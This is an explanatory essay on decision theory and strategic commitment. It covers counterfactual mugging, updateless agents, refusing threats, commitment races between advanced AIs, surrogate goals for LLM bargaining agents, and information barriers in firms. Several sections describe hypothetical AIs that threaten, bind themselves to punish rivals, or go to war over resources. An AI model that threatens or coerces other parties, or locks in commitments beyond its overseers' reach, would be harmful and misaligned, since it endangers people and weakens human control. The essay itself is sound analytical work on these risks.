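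An equal rival can't solve this just by refusing to watch the other AI's move, because it may still be able to predict that move from general knowledge of how such systems reason. This is the widest form of the exception so far, because an AI would have to avoid a great deal of information to be unable to predict the move. It might do better to settle its own choice before predicting anything, though a rival could try to do the same.

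Even then, it would want to know how bad a crash would be for the other AI. If the other AI preferred crashing to yielding, that AI would go straight no matter what, and swerving would be worth 2 instead of 0.

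## Can an agent commit in advance instead of staying ignorant?

An agent that has committed to a choice in advance can watch a rival closely, because nothing it sees will change what it does. Schelling mentions trucks with a sign warning that the driver has no control over the alarm and lock. The driver can hear and believe a robber's threat but still can't open the doors, so a robber who has read the sign gains nothing by threatening the driver. Earplugs might have given the driver the same protection, but they would also have blocked other sounds the driver needs to hear.

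Beth, who did better by not seeing Adam's demand, could use the same method. Suppose she binds herself to ask for 50 of the 100 units whatever he demands, and he knows it. Any demand above 50 would leave him with nothing, so he asks for 50. She can then look at his demand and still get as much as she would have by not looking. The small company in the procurement auction could likewise bind itself not to invest in either technology and then read the agency's report. The large company would bid high, and the small company would get 2, the same as if it had not read the report. Adam and the large company care what the other side knows only because it helps them predict what the other side will do.

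A policy is a rule that fixes what an agent will do after each thing it might observe. It can use some observations and disregard others.

### Counterfactual mugging

Beth needs something to hold her to her policy, such as a contract or a lock. An updateless agent would need no such device because it follows the policy that was best according to its earlier beliefs, even after learning facts that would favour another act. The usual illustration is a puzzle called counterfactual mugging.

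Omega, an honest being that is very good at predicting people, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $1,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. You first hear of the game after the coin has landed tails, when Omega asks for the money.

Paying now gains you nothing. But before the toss, a policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × 1,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $450, compared with $0 for refusing. An updateless agent therefore pays even though it knows the coin landed tails, because it acts as it would have wanted to before it knew.

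Vladimir Nesov introduced the puzzle in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) with a prize of $10,000, which makes paying worth $4,950 on average. He notes that someone who knew of the game in advance could sign a contract to forfeit $1,000 if they refused Omega. In the puzzle, the person learns of the game too late to sign one, so only their way of reasoning can make them pay.

Wei Dai published the first version of a theory that recommends paying five months later, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) imagines an AI that knows its own source code and holds all its memories and sensory data as one string of symbols. The AI considers what would follow if its code produced one output rather than another from that string, including what would happen in worlds where it never receives those data but something predicts how it would respond to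 them. In the puzzle, Omega makes such a prediction when the coin lands heads.

An updateless agent still uses what it observes, though the name, which came later, can suggest otherwise. In another of Dai's examples, an AI has to predict the colour of each ball drawn from an urn that starts with five red and five white. Its best policy is to count the balls already drawn and adjust its prediction, as an ordinary agent would. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference page on LessWrong, the forum where Nesov and Dai posted, defines the theory as choosing the mapping from observations to actions that is best according to one's prior beliefs. It adds that agents following causal or evidential decision theory refuse Omega when asked, though they would have agreed beforehand. Such an agent has a reason to rewrite itself before it meets Omega. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*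 suggests that updateless recommendations seem less absurd if people think of following them as cooperating with their past selves.

### Refusing to pay a threatener

Daniel Ellsberg described blackmail as a game in a 1959 lecture. The victim can resist or comply, and the threatener can accept the result or punish the victim. Ellsberg (1968) points out in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* that threats tend to be implausible because carrying them out would also hurt the threatener. The threatener can make a threat more believable by binding himself irrevocably, by staking something he would lose if he backed down, by leaving the victim unsure what would be rational, or by seeming irrational. The victim can also bind himself.

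Suppose a threatener demands 10 and can do damage worth 50. A victim known to pay loses 10 each time, while one known to refuse loses 50 only if someone makes the threat and carries it out anyway. If the probability of that is p, the victim who refuses loses 50p on average, so refusing is better than paying when p is below 20 percent.

Whether p is that low depends on the threatener. He gains 10 if the victim pays. If the victim refuses, he gains nothing by backing down and loses, say, 5 by carrying out the threat. So he has a reason to threaten someone known to refuse only if he misjudges that person, enjoys the damage, or wants to impress somebody else.

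A policy of refusing threats is hardest to keep when a threat arrives anyway and the threatener is certain to follow through. Suppose the agent would now lose 10 by paying and 50 by refusing. An agent that picks the better act will pay, and a threatener who can foresee this will threaten it. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) defend refusal even then in *Functional Decision Theory*. They apply their theory, a close relative of Dai's, to a blackmailer who writes only to people she predicts will pay. An agent called Fiona imagines having received the letter and reasons that if she were someone who refused, she would never have received it. She would therefore refuse, and the blackmailer, predicting this, doesn't write to her. Yudkowsky and Soares expect some readers to resist this as advice for real life. Their resistance is sensible when blackmailers predict badly, because Fiona's reasoning depends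 on the blackmailer predicting her refusal accurately.

A victim who refuses to pay can also learn from the threat. Suppose the message shows which of his weaknesses the threatener has found, and a quick repair cuts the damage from 50 to 30. The expected loss from refusing is then 30p, which is better than paying as long as p is below 33 percent. A victim who had made himself unreachable would still suffer the full 50 if the threatener went ahead.

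### Refusing some of the time

Refusing any offer below a fixed amount is wasteful when two parties honestly disagree about what is fair. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide 10 dollars, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. A responder who accepts any offer invites an offer of 1 dollar. But a responder who thinks 5 is fair and rejects anything less gets nothing from a proposer who offers 4 because they sincerely believe it is fair.

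The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that the responder should sometimes accept a low offer, but not often enough to make it profitable. Mikhail Samin's *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* gives the example of a proposer who offers 4 and keeps 6. If the responder accepts with probability just under 5/6, the proposer averages just under 6 × 5/6 = 5 and would have done slightly better by offering 5. For a low offer of x, the probability of accepting must stay below 5/(10 − x).

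| Offer | Proposer keeps | Highest acceptance rate | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 100% | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | just under 83% | 3.3 |
| 3 | 7 | just under 71% | 2.1 |
| 2 | 8 | just under 63% | 1.3 |
| 1 | 9 | just under 56% | 0.6 |

One of Samin's readers suggested accepting each offer with a probability equal to the share offered. This also makes 5 the proposer's best offer, but the responder then accepts an offer of 4 only 40 percent of the time, so the players lose more deals. Yudkowsky explains his own version in Astral Codex Ten's *Game Theory Of Michigan Muslims*. It lowers the acceptance rate a little further as offers get worse, so the proposer's average payoff falls slowly. He says the aim is to limit the losses from honest disagreement, not to punish greed, and concedes that nobody has derived the rule from first principles.

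The same method works against threats. If the victim in the earlier example pays with probability q, and the threatener always punishes a refusal, the threatener expects to gain 10q − 5(1 − q), which is negative when q is below one third. A victim who pays just under a third of the time therefore makes the threat unprofitable. If someone threatens him anyway, he loses about 37 on average, compared with 50 if he always refused.

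Samin also applies the method to Chicken, with a fair outcome worth 2 to each driver and a crash worth −100 to each. A driver who commits to going straight gets 5 if the other swerves. If the other swerves only 97 percent of the time, the committed driver averages 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85, less than the fair outcome. A driver who never swerved for a committed rival would crash every time.

But the victim has to know what the threatener stands to gain and lose. If the threatener lost nothing by carrying out the threat, even a small chance of payment would make threatening worthwhile. Samin advises never giving in to a threatener whose payoffs are completely unknown. In the example, the victim saves up to 13 per threat by knowing that the threatener loses 5 when it punishes. Randomised refusal therefore gives an agent a reason to investigate its opponents.

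### Does an updateless agent ever need to stay ignorant?

The researcher Martín Soto described updateless agents as afraid to learn more, in case what they learned made them exploitable. Yudkowsky disagreed, saying he did not recognise the idea.

1. Information hurts an agent when it leads the agent to do something its earlier self would have wanted to rule out. Seeing Adam's demand would have hurt Beth in this way.
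2. An updateless agent responds to each new fact as its earlier self would have wanted it to respond in that situation.
3. Its earlier self may have wanted it to disregard the fact. The agent can therefore learn the fact and still act exactly as it would have acted in ignorance.
4. In situations where using the fact is better, it can use it. Learning therefore never makes the best available policy worse, by the earlier self's own estimate.

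Savage remarked that an agent is free to ignore an observation, but this doesn't hold for agents that can't be sure they would ignore it. An updateless agent is sure that it would, and anyone who understands how it works can be sure too.

The argument deals well with several of the earlier cases. Suppose Beth adopts Yudkowsky's rule, and Adam asks for 60 by mistake. If she sees his demand, she settles for 40 about five times in six and averages 33, whereas she would get nothing by asking for 50 without looking, so she wants to look. The argument also covers Newcomb's problem, in which an evidential agent preferred not to look inside the closed box. An updateless agent can look, see the million dollars and still leave the other box alone, so the predictor has no reason to withhold the money.

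Committing in advance does less for agents who may make mistakes or whose priorities will change. Ann feared that she would misread a coin toss, and an agent that makes mistakes may also misapply its policy, though "never make the large bet" would be hard to get wrong. In the smoker's case, how much he cares about the harm will change. If he had tomorrow's priorities today, he would also want to act on the fact he would learn. He therefore needs to bind his priorities as well as his response to evidence.

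Yudkowsky allows one exception, where another agent punishes someone merely for having learned something. He calls such an agent perverse and says it must lose by its own standards when it does this. The exception is probably wider. A patient may leave a clinic because a clerk read her file out of curiosity, even if she is certain that the clerk will never use or repeat what was in it. She doesn't want people to know what it says, and by her own standards she loses nothing by leaving. No policy about how the clinic uses the file would satisfy her. Soto agrees that an updateless agent can go on learning, but doubts that it can tell in advance which facts it should let itself act on.

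### What a policy needs in order to work

Committing to a policy in advance can replace staying ignorant only if the agent can bind itself to the policy, others can recognise it, and it covers the situation that arises. An agent that would abandon its policy under enough pressure has not bound itself, and a rival that understands this will apply that pressure.

A commitment can be worth making even if others don't always recognize it. Suppose Omega predicts correctly with probability a. A person who would pay on tails can expect 500a − 50, and one who would refuse can expect 500(1 − a), so paying is the better policy if a is above 55 percent. Threats leave less room for error. In the earlier example, a threatener will make the threat if he thinks the victim is more than one-third likely to pay. If 30 percent of threateners misjudge a firm refuser and then carry out their threats, refusing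 costs the victim 15 on average, and he would do better to be known as a payer and lose 10.

AI systems might be able to show each other their policies directly. Anthony DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), notes that AIs could cooperate by making their choices depend on each other's source code, without needing an unusual decision theory. But this works only if others can read the program, which is difficult with trained neural networks.

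The last condition is the hardest to meet, because an agent has to write its policy before it knows what will happen. In the ultimatum game, suppose the proposer offers 1 and, if the responder turns it down, offers 5. If the responder treats the second offer as a fresh one and accepts it, the proposer gets 9 with probability 5/9 and 5 otherwise, an average of about 7.2, so the rule no longer protects the responder. Samin suggests rejecting every offer until the other side makes its last one, and randomising only then. A reader objected that people sometimes come back with a better offer for honest reasons, such as losing their alternative, and that a responder often can't tell whether the reason is honest.

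An agent that refuses threats also has to identify them correctly. Another reader pointed out that a bank isn't making a threat in the relevant sense when it says it will repossess a house unless the owner pays the mortgage, because repossession is in the bank's interest whether or not the warning works. An owner who refused on principle would lose the house. No one should stand firm against a boulder rolling down a hill either, but Samin would stand firm against an opponent who had deliberately made itself as unresponsive as a boulder to get its way. To tell these cases apart, an agent needs to know what the other party wants and how it came to behave as it does.

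Even the choice to pay Omega depends on which other beings the agent might meet. A reader of Nesov's post imagined a second being that rewards people who would have refused Omega. If both beings offer $1,000, paying Omega is the better policy only if the second being accounts for less than 31 percent of encounters. An agent will therefore choose better if it finds out how common each being is before it settles on a policy.

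### Delegation, contracts and reputation

People already use partial versions of advance commitment. Instructors at many universities cannot change a grade once it is on record, and Schelling observes that this rule protects them from threats. They can listen to every student's story because listening can't alter the grade. Time locks on bank vaults protect bank staff in the same way. The firm that avoided hearing its supplier's excuses could sign a contract that ended automatically after a late delivery. It could then hear the excuses and use them to decide whom to hire next.

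Delegation works by separating the person who learns from the person who can change the terms. If a board authorises a buyer to pay at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for months, the buyer can find out how badly the seller wants more but still cannot pay it. In a similar example from Schelling, trade negotiators with authority only over tariffs on cheese and cars cannot give way to a threat about some other tariff, however well they understand it.

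The parties to a contract can agree to cancel it. In Schelling's example, the seller of the house could find the person who took the buyer's bet and offer that person a modest sum to release the buyer. Schelling suggests betting with many people, so that finding them all costs too much.

Reputation can make a commitment credible without a third party, but only if others can see whether the agent keeps its word and the agent expects to deal with people again. An insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private citizen because it clearly needs to protect its reputation for later accidents. Secrecy removes this advantage, since people can't hold a party to an offer or refusal they never heard about. Reputation also gives an agent little reason to pay Omega, who will never come back. An updateless agent would pay anyway, which is the main difference between it and a person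 who keeps promises for the sake of future business.

People also have to commit early. Schelling warns that obstinacy does no good once the threatener has committed himself. Societies therefore make some commitments on everyone's behalf. According to *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, criminal laws against extortion act as a coalition that punishes threateners, and they work reasonably well because most people dislike risk. With this protection, a victim can read a blackmail letter and take it to the police.

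A developer who sends an AI agent to bargain could also choose a milder commitment than refusing every threat. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) studies agents that value a second goal as highly as their owner's real one, though the owner doesn't otherwise care about it. A threatener can then target the second goal and get the same response, and if he carries out the threat, the owner loses nothing of real value. The threatener is no worse off, and the owner doesn't have to work out who has the stronger bargaining position. But the threatener has to believe that the agent cares about the second goal, or he will threaten the real one.

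## Does early commitment bring back a reason not to learn?

A commitment works only if the agent makes it in time. Once Beth knows that Adam has bound himself to demand 99 of the 100 units, she gains nothing by binding herself to ask for 50, because both would then get nothing. She would rather have bound herself before she heard. An agent that relies on commitments may therefore want to avoid learning about its rivals until it has committed, and to commit early, when it still knows little about anything.

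In a commitment race, each side hurries to bind itself before learning what the other has done. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo explains how advanced AIs could get caught in one in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019).

1. Some agents choose purely by the expected consequences of the options they have now. They don't care whether someone created those options by behaving badly.
2. Such an agent gives in to a threat it believes, since by then giving in is the better option. It also makes threats whenever it expects the other side to give in. Kokotajlo calls these agents both cowards and bullies.
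3. When two of them meet, the one that commits first can get most of what it wants.
4. Both can foresee this, so each wants to commit before it learns of any commitment by the other.
5. If they commit in ignorance of each other, their commitments may clash, and then neither can back down.

Whether an agent commits "first" depends on how much it has learned about its rival by the time it chooses, not on the date it acts. An AI that acts today can lose to a commitment its rival will make next year if the AI has already predicted that commitment and adjusted to it.

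### What hurrying does to the decision

Suppose two AIs are playing Chicken. Each gets 3 if both swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one swerves, it gets 2 and the other gets 4. Each can either commit to going straight or wait and react. One of them thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its rival has already committed.

| | Rival has bound itself (20%) | Rival is waiting (80%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
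| Bind itself without looking | 0 | 4 | 3.2 |
| Wait and react | 2 | 3 | 2.8 |
| Look in secret, then bind itself only if the rival hasn't | 2 | 4 | 3.6 |

An AI does better by binding itself without looking than by waiting, as long as the chance that its rival is already bound is below one third. If both AIs start with the same 20 percent estimate, both bind themselves and crash, although each would have got 3 if both had waited. The last row shows that an AI still gains from looking first if it does so in secret. But if the rival knew the AI would look first, the rival would bind itself, and the AI would get 2.

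Early commitments can lead to disaster even when neither side is greedy. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that think briefly about fairness and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. The first uses the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the division with the highest product of the two sides' gains. The second uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. Suppose they have 100 units of computing power to divide, and the first AI has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the first AI 33 and the second 67, two-thirds of what each could have used. Their claims therefore add up to 117, each regards the other as a bully, and many years after making their commitments they end up at war.

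Kokotajlo argues that even a smart AI that saw this danger would weigh the benefits of further thought against the advantage of committing early, and that the race would push it to commit much sooner than was wise. People seldom ruin each other this way, but they also can't rewrite themselves. As a toddler, a friend of Kokotajlo's used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but fortunately she had no way to bind herself to do it. Kokotajlo himself once resolved to be updateless from then on, and was later glad that the resolution didn't bind him. He thinks commitment races might be a big problem.

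Making the commitment conditional doesn't obviously help. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, considers two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of some resource. Verifying what the other has done takes time, so both may lock in the demand before either finds out. Each could instead promise to drop the demand if it clashed with the other's. But a rival that knew about this promise could safely demand 60 percent, so each may prefer to make its demand unconditional.

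### Soto's trade-off

Soto argued in 2024 that commitment races are one instance of a general trade-off between learning and strategic strength. His simplest example is a version of counterfactual mugging, the puzzle about paying Omega, that replaces the coin with the trillionth digit of pi. An odd digit counts as tails and an even one as heads, so someone who doesn't know the digit and would pay can again expect $450. Knowing the digit might be useful for something else, but someone who works it out first and then acts on the answer will refuse to pay if it is odd, and so gets nothing if it is even.

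Soto's difficulty is that an agent usually doesn't know exactly when the digit will be useful or exactly which bets it will face. If it knew when the digit would be useful, it could calculate it then and forget it afterwards. It could also bind itself to accept the bets it would face, if it knew them, and then learn the digit freely.

In Chicken, the same problem makes even thinking risky. An agent that works out what its rival has reason to do has in effect predicted the rival's move, and the rival can exploit that prediction as if the agent had watched the move. An agent might therefore stop thinking and commit itself at once, in case further reasoning about the game would lead it to yield.

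The natural answer, to learn everything and then choose what to use, doesn't always work. If Beth looks at Adam's demand and only then decides whether to take it into account, she will still settle for 1 when he has asked for 99, and he can rely on that. She can prevent this by deciding beforehand to ignore what she sees, but then she has to decide without the knowledge that might have shown this to be a mistake.

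As Yudkowsky says, an updateless agent decides beforehand and so can read anything. But while it is still ignorant of the facts, it must choose which of them it will let change its behaviour. If it chooses badly, it will later know something important and be unable to act on it. Soto compares agents that commit early with gamblers who stake too much on a single estimate. They win a great deal if the estimate is right and may not survive if it is wrong. Agents that keep adjusting avoid those disasters, but other agents may exploit them until they have little left. Soto doesn't know which kind would do better in the long run, and thinks it unlikely that most superintelligences would settle on the same balance between committing and adjusting.

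### Would rational agents race at all?

Yudkowsky thinks that races to commit first occur only between agents that behave foolishly when a rival seems committed. He would apply his rule of sometimes refusing unfair offers no matter how early the other person had committed to a demand. Someone who expects this gains nothing by committing first, and Yudkowsky has no reason to avoid hearing about the commitment.

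DiGiovanni objects that the rival may have committed while expecting to meet a different sort of agent. Suppose a firm responder gives in to a demand for 9 of 10 dollars half the time, so that the rival earns 4.50 on average, less than the 5 from a fair split. The rival still does better by binding itself to demand 9 if it expects more than about 11 percent of the agents it meets to be pushovers, who always give in. A firm responder who meets this rival then averages 50 cents. If firm responders always refused, the rival would need to expect about 56 percent pushovers, but refusing more often also destroys more deals with people who are honestly mistaken about what is fair.

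Soto adds that a rival could adopt the same policy with a different idea of fairness, and punish Yudkowsky for departing from that idea. Yudkowsky replies that sufficiently smart agents won't reward whoever is more stubborn, but he grants there is a structural problem he doesn't know how to solve. Wei Dai, who has thought about the problem on and off since 2009, doubts that a good solution must exist, even in theory.

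Kokotajlo agrees with Yudkowsky that agents worth calling rational would probably cope with this problem, but he worries about AIs that use a standard decision theory, or that commit before they have worked out anything better. He also notes, though, that few real agents start out as the pure cowards and bullies of his argument. People get angry and take revenge, and societies punish kidnappers. If enough agents have such defences, an aggressive commitment mostly leads to damaging fights, and the incentive to race to commit first disappears.

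Yudkowsky's policy removes the reason not to learn only among agents that expect each other to follow something like it, and they can't simply assume this. In *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings*, Chan (2025) studies interactions in which agents influence each other without communicating, and warns that a language model may be exploited if it cooperates only because it expects other models to reason as it does.

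### Changing a commitment after thinking of something new

One danger of committing early is that the agent may have overlooked a possibility. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, propose that the agent should then ask what probability it ought to have given that possibility at the start, and follow the policy that would have been best on that basis. Unlike in ordinary updating, the agent adds the missed possibility to its original beliefs without revising their probabilities in light of what it has since observed.

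They illustrate the proposal with a driver, Alice, whose opponent can predict what she will do. She gets 0 if she goes straight and the opponent swerves, −1 if she yields, and −10 in a crash. She resolves to always go straight, because a normal opponent will foresee this and swerve. Then she sees the opponent go straight, and it occurs to her for the first time that some opponents may be "crazy" and go straight whatever she does.

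1. Let p be the probability she thinks she should have given to a crazy opponent. A policy of always going straight is worth −10p, because normal opponents swerve and crazy ones crash.
2. A policy of yielding to anyone who goes straight is worth −1. Normal opponents foresee it and go straight too, so she always yields.
3. If p is above one tenth, yielding is better. An open-minded Alice therefore swerves, while a closed-minded one keeps to her original plan and may crash.

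But a normal opponent can exploit this by going straight on purpose, so that the thought of crazy opponents occurs to Alice. Her openness to reconsidering lowers her result by 1 against each normal opponent and raises it by 9 against each crazy one. An agent could refuse to reconsider whenever doing so would expose it to exploitation, but with p at 20 percent that would lower Alice's expected result from −1 to −2. Macé and colleagues show that no policy can always avoid exploitation and also be the best according to the agent's improved beliefs, and they choose to accept some exploitation.

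The researcher Abram Demski uses a different case in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024). Omega asks an updateless agent for $100 because of a coin toss, and the agent pays. Omega then comes back every week and asks again because of the same toss. By the agent's original beliefs, the argument for paying is as good each time as it was at first, so if those beliefs never change, the agent will have paid $5,200 by the end of a year. In *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a 2026 reference page, Demski describes the aim as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on the evidence.

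Open-mindedness makes early commitment less dangerous, so it weakens the case for studying at length first. But it doesn't tell the agent which changes to allow. Soto and Demski found that this choice remained open when they tried to build a theory of updateless agents that learn by reasoning. Soto therefore sees open-mindedness as a sensible way to live with the trade-off, though others still hope it can do more.

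### How many facts are traps?

An agent that learns by trial and error can try something it never recovers from, such as eating a poisonous mushroom. Learning theorists call this an exploration trap. By analogy, Soto uses "information trap" for something an agent is worse off for having learned.

In *UDT1.01*, a researcher who writes as Diffractor tries to adapt updateless decision theory to agents with limited computing power. Such an agent can't plan a response to every possible observation, partly because it has to observe what various plans would lead to before it can tell which are good. Soto reports promising results from Diffractor indicating that good updateless policies are not very hard to compute and do well in the long run, on the assumption that not too much information is harmful to learn.

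This assumption is close to the point in dispute, so the results can't show that traps are rare. They do suggest that an agent doesn't need a perfect way to detect traps if traps are rare. The assumption seems reasonable for an agent studying nature, because nature doesn't respond to how the agent bargains. It is less safe among rivals, who may set traps deliberately, as Alice's opponent did. Good long-run results are also little help to an agent that made one irrevocable mistake early on.

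### Committing first and looking afterwards

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), where ASI means artificial superintelligence, offers a more practical reply. Its main claim is that nobody has to hurry. If two AIs can learn about each other only by simulation, each can think for as long as it likes, then commit, and only then simulate the other. An AI would run out of time only if it thought for so long that nobody else had the computing power to simulate it.

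To limit the damage if the commitments clash, each AI uses a graduated punishment. Suppose each has claimed 51 percent of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other holds above the 49 percent it left for the other, plus half a percent for every percent by which its own share falls short of 51. Both end up with 47 percent. Without the extra punishment, an AI could claim 70 percent at no risk, since it would get 70 percent from a rival that gives in and still keep 49 percent against an AI that claimed 51.

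The method works best when the claims add up to only slightly more than 100 percent. Under the same rule, two AIs that claimed 60 percent each would end up with 20 percent each, and two that claimed 67 percent each would destroy everything. The AIs with different ideas of fairness, which claimed 67 and 50 percent, would be left with 33 and 17. That is better than a war, but it wastes half of what they had to divide.

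Within days, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw. If an agent can't respond to anything, the only way to get something from it is to accept its terms. It therefore seems sensible to add an exception to one's commitment and yield to a rival that made itself unresponsive before it could have known about the exception. This improves the result against such rivals without encouraging them, since they couldn't have known they would benefit. But if everyone adds the exception, an AI that makes itself unresponsive without knowing about it will win, and the race may start again. The author also came to doubt that an AI could be sure of not accidentally imagining its rival too accurately. The remaining argument is that graduated punishment can keep a small clash from becoming a disaster.

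Even if this reply had succeeded, the AI would have had a reason to avoid learning only what its rival will do, and only until the AI had committed.

Another proposal is to make every commitment provisional for a fixed period, after which each party can confirm or withdraw its own after seeing the others'. Two AIs that had both demanded 60 percent would then have a chance to notice that their demands conflict. The danger is that the parties would enter a second race, this time to confirm first.

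### Making a clash less costly

A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever strategies they started with. One example is a surrogate goal, which gives a threatener something harmless to threaten. Another is an agreement about what to do if bargaining fails.

Suppose one AI has committed to demand 50 of 100 units and another has committed to demand 80. Without an agreement, they fight and both get nothing. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies agents that bargain through programs, each of which can depend on the others. The programs can include a clause for renegotiating if the demands clash. Under certain conditions, such clauses can ensure that no agent does worse than if it had given in completely. The first AI would then get at least 20, which is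 what a demand for 80 leaves, and the second at least 50. These minimums always fit within the 100 units when demands clash, because the more the two sides ask for in total, the less they leave each other.

The clause doesn't require the AIs to agree about fairness, and it was disagreement about fairness that led to war in Kokotajlo's example. It also needn't reward aggression, since it can limit the second AI to the 50 it would have got by conceding. But once fighting does less damage, each side may be tempted to ask for more. If the first AI raised its demand from 50 to 90, the second would be sure of only 10. The second AI therefore has reason to accept the clause only if it believes the first would have made the same demand without the clause.

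A safe Pareto improvement makes both committing in ignorance and waiting to learn less dangerous. It doesn't remove the advantage of committing first, because a higher demand still leaves the other side with less. AIs also have to remain able to use such an improvement. If a developer forbids an AI to change its values without human approval, and a war then kills everyone who could approve, the AI can no longer adopt a surrogate goal. In April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk was planning to test whether current models recommend commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements. It expects advanced AIs to use these improvements by default, but it isn't confident enough to do nothing about the risk that they won't.

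### Which information is dangerous?

Soto says the trade-off arises for every possible piece of information. This is true in principle, because someone like Omega could tie a bet to any fact the agent doesn't yet know. But the expected loss depends on how likely such a bet is. Working out the digit of pi costs an agent $450 if Omega later offers a bet on that digit. If the chance of this is one in a million, the expected cost is less than a twentieth of a cent, and almost any practical use for the digit would be worth more. The same is normally true of the melting point of an alloy or the structure of a virus, since nobody treats the agent differently for knowing it.

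A commitment race gives an agent reason to avoid one kind of information, namely a rival's commitments and ways of reasoning, because the rival decides what to do by predicting how the agent will respond to them. The reason is strongest among roughly equal parties, since a dominant party can stand firm without moving first. It is also temporary, because once the agent has bound itself, it can study its rival as closely as it likes.

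That relief may not last, because no policy covers everything. When a new dispute arises, the agent will already know its rival well and can't unlearn what it knows. It could then commit to basing its demands only on rough facts about the rival, such as its size. The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions that AIs might do this for fear of exploitation. This commitment would restrict what the agent acts on in one negotiation, but leave it free to use its more detailed knowledge to predict prices or defend its computers.

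The boundary between what to learn and what to avoid is hardest to draw around subjects that have many uses and also help to predict rivals. An AI that studies chip factories to improve its own hardware will also learn how much computing power its rivals can buy, and perhaps how well they can predict its behavior. Economics, psychology and the theory of machine learning all help explain how other agents bargain. Game theory is the hardest case, because an agent needs it to choose a good commitment, but studying it may also lead the agent to give in. Kokotajlo suggests that an AI could keep learning but put off detailed thought about what hostile agents might commit to until it has found principles of bargaining that work well. The AI would then avoid one line of thought within a subject while studying the rest.

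A race to commit could still reduce what an AI knows when it commits. If the AI spends a year studying physics before choosing a policy, its rivals have a year to bind themselves and make sure it knows they have done so. An AI that expects this may choose its policy first and study physics afterwards. It then ends up with the same knowledge but a worse commitment. For instance, it might promise to retaliate with a weapon and discover only later that the weapon doesn't work.

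## Can information be kept in one part of a system and away from another?

An organisation can learn a fact and still keep it from some of its members. In the procurement auction, the small company did better by leaving the agency's report unread until it had bid. It could instead let its lawyers read the report at once, as long as the people who decide on investments and bids heard nothing from them until the bid was in. An information barrier is a rule or mechanism that keeps information in one part of an organisation or system from reaching another.

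### Advisers and traders in the same firm

Large securities firms advise companies on mergers and also trade shares. An adviser may hear of a takeover weeks before the public does. A trader who knew about it could buy the target's shares first, which is usually illegal and would drive clients away. The firm has to know about takeovers to advise on them, so it tries to keep the news from its traders.

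In 2012, staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, reported on information barriers at 19 brokerage firms. *Broker-Dealer Concepts* (2012), the law firm Proskauer's account of that report, describes the usual arrangement.

1. The firm puts each department on a "private side", which regularly receives inside information, or a "public side", which sells, trades and publishes research.
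2. Private-side staff work behind doors with key cards, and only approved members of a deal team can open its files.
3. When they learn something that could move a share price, they tell a compliance office called the control room, which decides whether to put the company on a monitoring list.
4. Compliance staff check trading in the listed companies for signs of a leak.
5. If the bankers need help from someone on the public side, the firm records that this person has come over the wall.

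Under eCFR's *Trading “on the basis of” material nonpublic information in insider trading cases*, a US federal rule, the firm has a defence even if someone else there knew about the takeover. It has to show that the person who decided on the trade was unaware of the information and that the firm had reasonable procedures to prevent illegal trades.

Brewer and Nash formalized a similar rule for market analysts in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989). They sort a firm's files by company and group competing companies into "conflict of interest classes". An analyst may open a file on a company if she has already opened that company's files, or if she has opened none of its competitors' files. A new analyst can therefore start with any company. If she opens an oil company's files, she can still open a bank's files, but never another oil company's.

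This rule doesn't stop colleagues from passing information on. Suppose Ana can read about Oil Company A and a bank, while Ben can read about Oil Company B and the same bank. If Ana copies a fact about A into the bank's file, Ben can read it there. Brewer and Nash therefore add a rule that an analyst may write to a company's files only if she can't read undisguised information about any other company. Taken literally, this stops Ana from writing to either client's files. Everyone may read data that the firm has disguised so that nobody can tell which company it came from.

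Brewer and Nash also prove that a firm needs at least as many analysts as there are companies in its largest class. If that class is five car makers, the firm needs five analysts, and more if they choose badly. For example, if all five open the files of the same oil company, none of them can read the files of its rival.

Barriers meant to stop information passing between people often fail. The SEC (2012) reported a significant amount of undocumented contact between staff with inside information and staff who might profit from it. At some firms, senior executives received confidential information from one department while running another that could trade on it. The SEC (2023) alleged that Virtu, which carried out orders for large investors and also traded for itself, had told customers that its own traders couldn't see customers' data. According to the complaint, almost anyone at the firm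 could see the data for about 15 months with two widely shared usernames and passwords. Virtu's brokerage arm agreed to pay $2.5 million without admitting or denying the allegations, and the SEC dropped its other claims (SEC, *Virtu Financial, Inc.; Virtu Americas LLC*, 2025).

Trading records also provide evidence of leaks. Haselmann, Leuz and Schreiber, in *Conflicts of Interest in Banks*, find that banks buy their borrowers' shares in the weeks before good news and sell before bad news, even when the news surprises the market. The study covered 168 million trades around 39,994 corporate events in Germany, according to ProMarket. The pattern appears when a bank has private information about the borrower, and Haselmann and colleagues rule out better industry knowledge as the explanation. Some of the information seems to travel through central risk management, a department that has to see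 what both the lending and trading sides are doing.

### Clean rooms

A software company that wants to make a product compatible with a competitor's has to learn how the competitor's program works without copying its code, so in a clean-room project it divides the work.

1. One team takes the existing program apart and works out what it does.
2. That team writes a specification, which describes the functions but contains none of the original code.
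3. Another team, which has never seen the original, writes a new program from the specification.

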